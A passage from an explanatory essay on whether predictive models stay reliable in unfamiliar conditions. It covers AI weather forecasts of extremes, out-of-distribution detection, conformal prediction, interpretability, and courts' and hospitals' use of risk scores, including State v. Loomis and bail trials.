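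Van Velthoven and colleagues also reran the older comparison of single forecasts. For heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the European Centre's estimates. HRES had smaller errors with both datasets only for wind records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated all the single forecasts in the same way before comparing them. Two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, then carried the most information about extremes in most settings, including records.

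Results are more mixed for tropical cyclones, where emergency planners need to know both the storm's position and its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics ensemble predicted more accurately.

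At least for record heat, solving the equations of the atmosphere no longer predicts whether a record will be broken better than AI models do. This doesn't settle whether AI models can forecast conditions unlike any in their training data, because they are trained on data from the whole globe, and a record temperature for London may be ordinary in Madrid. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

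The AI models also depend on physics. They learn from ERA5, which combines observations with a physics-based model, and most of them start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the current weather. Models that work directly from observations are only now appearing, and none of these studies tested one.

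## How to detect that a case is unlike the training data

A weather forecaster can check tomorrow's predicted temperature against the local record to see whether it would be unprecedented, but a judge or nurse who receives a risk score usually has no similar check. The model's own confidence, the probability it gives to its preferred answer, is an unreliable warning because it can be highest for cases that resemble nothing in the training data.

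### Confidence far from the data

A logistic regression with one input, an intercept of 0 and a weight of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 for an input of 1. For an input of 10, it gives 0.999999998, even if no training case had an input above 2. The model's confidence depends only on how far the input is from the point where the probability is 50%, regardless of where the training cases were.

Even a change of units can produce extreme inputs. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre. Many other countries use micromoles per litre, which makes the number about 88 times as large. A model given a value in the wrong unit could make a nearly certain prediction about a healthy patient.

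Neural networks can behave in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common type built from units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof has four steps:

1. The network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, its score for every class is a weighted sum of the inputs.
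2. If we keep multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows in proportion to the size of the input.
4. The network's confidence therefore approaches 100%.

This happens in almost every direction, unless two classes have identical weights in the same region, which is very unlikely in a trained network. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover X-rays, whose pixel values are bounded.

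Recalibrating the network by dividing all its class scores by a constant doesn't help, because a large enough input cancels the division. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high. Networks that score a case by its similarity to individual training cases give every class about the same probability far from the data, because all the similarities approach zero. Hein and colleagues trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on images of random noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score overtakes the others as inputs move away from the training data.

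These remedies deal with inputs extremely far from the training data, but a patient at a new hospital may differ from it much less obviously.

### Distance, density and disagreement

A detector can measure how far a new case lies from the training cases instead of relying on the model's confidence. For images, it usually compares the values in the network's last hidden layer rather than the pixels. This works only if whatever makes the case unusual affects those values.

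*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. A distance detector separated the dogs from familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. Even when a network has learned useful features, irrelevant ones may obscure them. In tests on four larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and features that helped to detect one kind could make another kind harder to detect.

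A density detector estimates how common each kind of input is in the training data and flags the rare ones. Suppose a blood test has an average of 0 among familiar patients and 2 among unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar patients' distribution flags very low values as well as very high ones, and has an AUC of 0.86. A cruder detector that treats higher values as more suspicious has an AUC of 0.92. Li, Lu and colleagues use the same two distributions to show that a better description of the training data can make a worse detector. Good detection depends on how much more common a value is among unfamiliar patients than among familiar ones, but the training data include only familiar patients.

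Developers can also train several models and flag the cases on which they disagree. This could help with the three X-ray models that agreed on every training case but disagreed on a shadow without a marker. It fails if all the models learn the same shortcut, because they will agree on the wrong answer. More training data can also make disagreement less informative. Ten logistic regressions, each fitted to a million cases, will extend almost the same curve to an input of 10. Li, Lu and colleagues found that a related method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew.

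A general objection to detectors based on confidence is that users want to know whether a case comes from a different distribution, but the detectors measure how easily the model can decide between the labels it knows. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may be unsure about a photograph showing both, even if such photographs are familiar, and it may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separate them. Across 14 networks, these detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

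The objection is convincing about what such a detector can establish, but the detector can still be useful. Catching a third of unfamiliar cases may justify a few false alarms, provided nobody assumes that the cases it doesn't flag are safe.

Developers can add a class for "anything else", but they have to supply examples of it. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class. It flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers. In another experiment, they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions for unfamiliar images, and its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar things fell by more than 10%. That loss would matter to a hospital with a new scanner, which would usually prefer a model that still works to one that flags every image.

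### What the theorems rule out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a learner that sees only familiar cases can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if, as the number of training cases grows, the learner's error approaches the lowest that any detector of the allowed kind could achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration.

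Detection is not learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is possible. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either group. The best decision then depends on how common that input is among unfamiliar cases, and the learner has no examples of those. Detection can be impossible even without overlap. For a standard type of neural network, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to compare detectors, and again found several conditions under which detection is not learnable.

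Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They found that detection may not be learnable even if familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap and any kind of detector is allowed. But it becomes learnable if a gap of known width separates the two groups. For example, if no unfamiliar case lies within a distance of 1 from any familiar one, the detector can accept every new case within that distance of a training case and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and with enough training data it rejects hardly any familiar ones.

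This depends mainly on the assumption about the gap, and justifying that assumption requires enough knowledge of the unfamiliar cases. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. Their theorems cover cases whose correct label is missing from the training data, such as a new disease, but not familiar-looking patients whose risk has changed.

### A guarantee for familiar conditions

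Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It adds a margin of error to a model's predictions, with a guarantee of how often the margin will contain the truth. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the simplest version. For a model that predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, it could work as follows:

1. The developers hold back 99 patients and record how far each prediction was from the actual stay.
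2. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, which might be 1.5 days.
3. If the model predicts five days for a new patient, they report a range of 3.5 to 6.5 days.

The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This works for any model, however opaque or inaccurate, although a bad model will have very wide ranges. The guarantee requires the 100 patients to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Patients drawn independently from one distribution meet this condition.

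When the outcome is a category, the method produces a set of possible outcomes. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) gives the example of a person on probation whose set contains both a felony arrest and a misdemeanour arrest. An official could then expect an arrest without knowing which kind. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) tried the method on records from a large city's probation department.

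Such sets are less useful when the only possible answers are yes and no. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, point out that a system could reach 90% coverage by answering "either" for 90% of patients and giving the other 10% a wrong answer. The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients. If 95% of patients are white and 5% are black, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of black patients and still meet a 90% target. In a test with seven skin conditions, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma.

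Coverage can also fall when conditions change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and coverage fell short of the target at two others. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics brought coverage back to the target.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a larger failure. Five models for diagnosing chronic kidney disease had perfect AUCs on held-back patients from India. On patients from Boston, their AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and coverage was 21 to 25% against a target of 90%. One model's coverage equalled the share of Boston patients with the disease, which is what it would get by diagnosing everyone. But this is weak evidence about what hospitals should expect, because the test had only 97 patients and Eniolade had to fill in seven of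 the 24 inputs with typical values from the Indian data.

Barber and colleagues proved a limit on how much coverage a shift can cost. Let tᵢ be the largest difference between the probabilities that held-back case i's distribution and the new case's distribution give to any event. If the cases are independent and the developers give case i a weight of wᵢ, between 0 and 1, then

loss of coverage ≤ 2(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

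If every tᵢ is 5%, a range with a 90% target still has at least 80% coverage. When conditions drift gradually, developers can give older cases less weight. With Australian electricity data, this weighting kept coverage close to 90% during a long period when ordinary conformal prediction fell far below that level. Nobody can calculate this minimum coverage for a new hospital without knowing how different its patients and their outcomes are.

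If only the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), developers can reweight the held-back cases, provided they can estimate how the mix differs. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) discusses online methods, which adjust as new cases arrive, as a response to drift. One approach compares recent coverage with the target and corrects for the difference, but it needs a steady supply of outcomes.

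### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain, leaving difficult cases to a person. Usually it answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Some researchers have used conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible labels, and accepted an answer whenever the set contains only one. Mehrtens and colleagues object that the method guarantees how often the sets include the correct label across all cases, but not among single-label sets alone. They recommend choosing the threshold directly, so that accuracy on the answered cases exceeds a stated level with high probability.

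That approach needs plenty of held-back data, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer cases for estimating accuracy. It also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution and that the model is less confident when it is wrong. Neither assumption holds for the patient whose creatinine is reported in the wrong unit.

Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. The Michigan test of the second Epic Sepsis Model, for example, left out 30% of sepsis cases. A hospital therefore needs to know how many of the patients who matter most get no prediction from a model.

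### Changes that the inputs don't show

A detector that uses only a model's inputs cannot find concept shift that leaves the distribution of those inputs unchanged. Suppose police start making arrests for an offence they used to ignore, but defendants still have the same mix of ages and records. Any quantity calculated from these inputs, including risk scores, distances and disagreement between models, would have the same distribution as before.

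The size of a change in the inputs may be a poor guide to how much a model's reliability falls. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight models that predicted details of business orders, such as payment terms. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight tasks. But conformal coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another, and the detectors' readings were almost uncorrelated with the size of the fall.

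A better warning sign was how heavily a model relied on its most important input. Across the eight tasks, this reliance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. But the model that lost only 0.1 points also relied heavily on one input, and the relationship was much weaker for random forests and neural networks.

To detect concept shift, users have to compare predictions with outcomes, which takes time. Suppose a court releases 50 people a month with a risk score of 30%, and their true rearrest rate falls to 20%. With 100 outcomes, chance typically moves the observed rate by four or five percentage points, so a ten-point difference would start to stand out. The court releases 100 people in two months, but if the label is rearrest within two years, it has to wait 26 months for all their outcomes. By then it has released 1,300 people with the wrong score.

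Early outcomes can shorten the wait for final ones. Ohlin, for example, used first-year parole violations to estimate the five-year total. This works only while the relationship between early and final outcomes stays the same.

Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released. When a hospital's model starts to predict more heart attacks than occur, a routine calibration check can't show whether the model is outdated or staff have used its warnings to prevent some heart attacks.

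### Predicting failures from inside the model

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's internal activity on familiar data can be used to predict how the network will behave in new conditions.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was correct and also properly nested, like (()). A network could therefore classify these strings perfectly by either counting brackets or checking their nesting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers but aren't nested. Some networks followed the counting rule and others came close to the nesting rule. Another 18 classified these strings by their first bracket alone, although they didn't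 use this rule on familiar strings, where it would often have failed.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked at the networks' attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation. In some networks, a component's attention distinguished places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from places where they didn't. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those that showed such a component on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Of the networks that mostly followed the rule on unfamiliar strings, 68% had the component.

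In a test on networks held back from the analysis, the presence of this internal component predicted the nesting rule with an AUC of 0.85. The training settings alone, such as the number of layers, gave 0.95. But when the held-back networks had a combination of settings that the predictor hadn't seen, the component predicted better than the settings, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.54.

The component didn't always cause the behaviour it predicted. When the researchers switched off the attention patterns, networks with one version of the component followed the nesting rule less often, but networks with another version followed it more often. People can therefore predict a model's behaviour from its internals without understanding how it works.

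These results are encouraging, but the task is much harder for a hospital, which usually has one model, and nobody has a list of the rules that model might have learned. The researchers had hundreds of similar networks and knew the possible rules in advance.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that people should judge explanations of models partly by whether they predict failures that nobody has yet observed. They also want explanations to be falsifiable, so that a test could prove them wrong, and reproducible, so that they hold across repeated analyses and different data. In their assessment, none of four common families of methods meets all three standards, and attention patterns meet none. The bracket experiment suggests that the verdict on attention patterns is too harsh, at least for small networks. Predicting new failures is still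 a good standard, because an explanation that fits only behaviour already seen gives no warning of how a model might fail at the next hospital.

### What people who know the subject notice

The pneumonia project is the clearest example of people noticing a problem that these methods would miss. A distance detector would probably not have flagged asthma patients, because they were in the training data, but the rule about asthma was readable, so the researchers could see that something was wrong.

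Medical knowledge seems to help most when people can see what a model relies on. Even then they can miss a lot, as the researchers at first did with chronic lung disease and chest pain.

Lee, Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Koh and colleagues on knee X-rays, in which a model's performance improved significantly after specialists corrected its predictions. The model used concepts that specialists had defined, so they could check them. The experiment shows that experts can correct mistakes in a model designed for that purpose, but not that they would notice when an ordinary model had started to fail.

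Experts may also help earlier, during the collection of training data. The Covid-19 X-ray collections curated by medical professionals lacked the shortcuts in sharpness and contrast that COVIDx contained. However, that comparison covered only four collections, which may have differed in other ways. A more direct test would give doctors and automatic detectors the same series of cases, with a known change partway through, and count the failures each caught.

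## Whether accuracy alone justifies relying on a model

Doctors and judges usually predict no better than a simple formula, though they may notice facts that it misses. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and parole violation. In all but one, the formulas did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and colleagues' *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63 of them and the experts in 8, with little difference in the other 65.

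### Why formulas win, and the broken leg

A formula is more consistent than an expert because it always gives the same answer for the same facts, regardless of a defendant's manner or a judge's tiredness. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges, including Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions. Judges in that study released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people charged with minor offenses and treating low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it followed the same patterns more consistently.

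Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, and the records may not include any professor who had one. The doctor doesn't need records, because anyone who knows how people get to a cinema can work out that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely. This is understanding in Woodward's sense, and here it improves the prediction.

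Experts tend to see too many cases as exceptions to a formula. Suppose a formula is right for 70 of 100 people and an expert reverses 20 of its predictions. If the expert chooses those 20 no better than at random, on average 14 of them were right and 6 were wrong, so accuracy falls to 62%. Overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks.

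Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, while the rest did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose case files described aggravating circumstances, while the unsuccessful ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predicted misconduct. The sample included only 62 judges, but the result suggests that some people can recognise when an algorithm has missed something important about a case.

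### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't require explanations of how its models work, because it has never required them for treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed people. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this made cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than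 the comparison group.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is better evidence than a good explanation. In such cases, choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it means missing diseases that the more accurate one would have found. But he doesn't think a high AUC is enough. He would limit each model to the specific task on which researchers have tested it, compare it with existing care in trials that measure benefits to patients, and keep auditing it as conditions change.

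The comparison with drugs is helpful, but aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local scanners, record-keeping and habits of treatment. The septic shock network trained in Boston lost accuracy in Amsterdam partly because the two hospitals recorded different things. A model may therefore need retesting more often than a drug.

London also thinks the pneumonia case is a poor argument for readable models, because the mistake would have been to use the network for a decision nobody had tested it on. That is correct, but a trial would have exposed the problem only after doctors had sent some asthma patients home, whereas the readable rule revealed it beforehand.

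### What the mammography trial licenses

A recent Swedish trial provides the kind of evidence London asks for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, a program scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores.

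| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, improved without an increase in false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Cancers found between screenings are a more direct measure of what screening misses. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This met the study's goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

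The sensitivity figures are hard to interpret because two large random groups should contain about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group. Some of the extra 65 would probably have been diagnosed later in the comparison group, but others might never have made anyone ill. If both groups had had 93 cancers between screenings, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Longer follow-up would show how many of those additional cancers were worth finding.

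The trial gives screening programmes good reason to use this software in the same way if they invite similar women, have similar equipment and normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. This holds even if nobody knows how the network recognises a tumour. The trial doesn't justify removing the radiologists, using the software on women who already have symptoms, or buying another product. It is also weaker evidence for the United States, where the alternative to AI is usually a single radiologist reading each mammogram.

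The radiologists' role also matters to the wider debate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque models that act on their own, but not against all opaque medical models.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models, whose workings they can follow, for such decisions. Her main premise is that these models are usually as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and past arrests. For Broward County, an algorithm produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone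 with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

The premise holds up well for criminal justice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, possibly because it has few inputs and little complexity to exploit. The premise is less secure for images. Rudin thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and reports she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, though one researcher's experience is limited evidence. The pneumonia project supports her, since a readable model eventually became more accurate than the original regression. But that took nearly two decades, and a hospital choosing a model in 1997 did face a trade-off.

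Another premise is that people can't rely on a second model built to explain an opaque one. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, and if it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about it 10% of the time. An explanation can also match the original's outputs but misstate how the original produced them. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, an explanatory model could wrongly show race as the reason for a black person's high-risk score, even if the original never used race.

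These are real dangers, but Rudin goes too far in concluding that people then can't trust the original model. Trust can come from a trial instead, as it does for the mammography software. An imperfect explanation can also help find faults. DeGrave and colleagues didn't have a full account of their Covid-19 networks, but they still showed that a marker in the corner of an X-ray changed the diagnosis.

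Rudin's most practical point is that judges need to know which facts a model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A judge who wrongly believes that the score already includes the seriousness of the crime will give it too little weight. If the model is a published checklist, anyone can see which facts it leaves out.

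She also warns that complicated forms lead to mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 answers. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error. But if only six inputs affect the risk score, as equivant maintains, and each depends on a single answer, about 6% of scores would be wrong. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the actual share of wrong scores, which is a reason to publish the formula.

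Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. London objects to giving up accuracy, but neither rule requires that, so he and Rudin disagree mainly about how often people must choose between accuracy and interpretability. The weaker rule would help show whether each new model forces that choice. The stronger rule would already count against using COMPAS in Broward County.

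A readable model can still be unreliable in new conditions, though. Montana and colleagues' smaller Chicago model was simple enough to read, but its forecasts for the younger generation were far too high.

### Owing someone a reason

Patients mostly want their doctors to be right, but a defendant facing prison may also dispute the state's grounds for deliberately harming them. Many people believe the state owes the defendant reasons they can challenge, even if its forecast is accurate.

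A defendant can appeal against a bad reason given by a judge, but has less to challenge when the decision rests on a secret formula. This is true even if, as some argue, judges' minds are opaque too and the reasons they give are rationalisations.

Being able to read a model's formula doesn't fully justify relying on it. "You are male and 19" completely explains a high score from Rudin's three rules, but it is a poor reason for a longer sentence because it isn't something the defendant did. A forecast also can't determine what punishment a crime deserves. Bail depends more on prediction, so accuracy matters more there, but the people a judge detains have not been convicted and should at least be able to correct wrong information about them.

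The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered some of these issues in *State v. Loomis*. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and, according to the opinion published by FindLaw, pleaded guilty to two less severe charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk, along with a warning that the scores should not determine the severity of a sentence. The judge mentioned the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

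The defense argued in *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2016) that this use of COMPAS violated Loomis's right to due process. Its main objections were that Loomis couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

The court unanimously upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, that the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. But it allowed COMPAS at sentencing only "by circumscribing its use", as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the opinion. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every sentencing report that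 includes COMPAS scores has to warn the judge that:

- the company treats its formula as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the facts;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
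- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

The court's answer about secrecy is only partly satisfactory. Checking the inputs would let Loomis correct a wrong date of birth, but not argue that the formula gives age too much weight. The warnings are accurate, and the fourth describes the problem of distribution shift well. But a judge can't tell from them whether scores in Wisconsin are too high or too low, or by how much, and can only respond by trusting the score a little less. A local validation study would be more useful.

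### What judges do with the scores

Even a very accurate risk score has no effect if judges ignore it. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits, and that the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Missed hearings and new crimes before trial also rose slightly. The law changed several things at once, so its effects can't be attributed to the scores alone.

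A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, isolates the effect of the scores better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. In a randomly chosen half, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment's scores and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature, without a deposit. The paper counts a decision as an error if the judge released someone who went on to miss a hearing or commit a crime, or required cash bail from someone who would have done neither.

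Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but random assignment gets around this. Let p be the share of people who would get into trouble if released on a signature. Then

errors = released and in trouble + (1 − p − released and not in trouble)

The researchers can observe both groups of released people. They don't know p, but it should be the same in both halves of the experiment, so it cancels out when they subtract one error rate from the other. Suppose the judge releases 72 of every 100 people without seeing the scores, and 14 of those released get into trouble. With the scores, the judge releases 75, and 15 get into trouble. The scores then prevent one error per 100 cases, though the total number of errors remains unknown.

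In the trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. The error rate didn't change significantly. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

That last result doesn't show that the judge ranked defendants better than the scores did. The recommendation came from a local formula that combined the scores with the county's tolerance for risk, and a more lenient formula could have used the same scores. The trial also covered only one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the interim figures as an illustration of their method rather than final results.

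Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they find little sign that judges follow the scores blindly. They cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, such as jailing up to 41.9% fewer people, came from a simulation in which the algorithm made the decisions, so a court that leaves judges free to ignore the score can't expect the same results.

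### Ontario's proposals

Canada has no law specifically governing how its police or criminal courts use AI. In October 2026, after consulting more than 1,400 people, the Law Commission of Ontario published *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), which makes 29 recommendations. *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (2025), an earlier commission paper, examined risk scores, but the final recommendations cover a wider range of uses, from facial recognition to AI-generated evidence.

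*Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that the commission wants provincial legislation based on a precautionary principle, which usually means guarding against serious harm before there is proof that it will occur. Institutions would have to disclose which AI systems they use, assess each system's impact and keep auditing it. The law would also set risk categories and protect judges' independence. The commission's *Project Overview* adds a public register of AI systems, a dedicated supervisory body and special rules for AI evidence.

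Continuous auditing could supply what the Loomis warnings lack, provided the audits compare predictions with outcomes among local defendants and someone publishes the results. It would also make the institutions that hold the records responsible for testing, as the Supreme Court of Canada did in Ewert's case.

The commission also wants more legal aid funding so that defence lawyers can challenge AI evidence, and a centre to train those lawyers and support test cases. This part of the plan may matter most to an individual defendant, because a right to dispute a risk score is of little use if the defendant's lawyer doesn't know what calibration is or can't afford an expert to check it.
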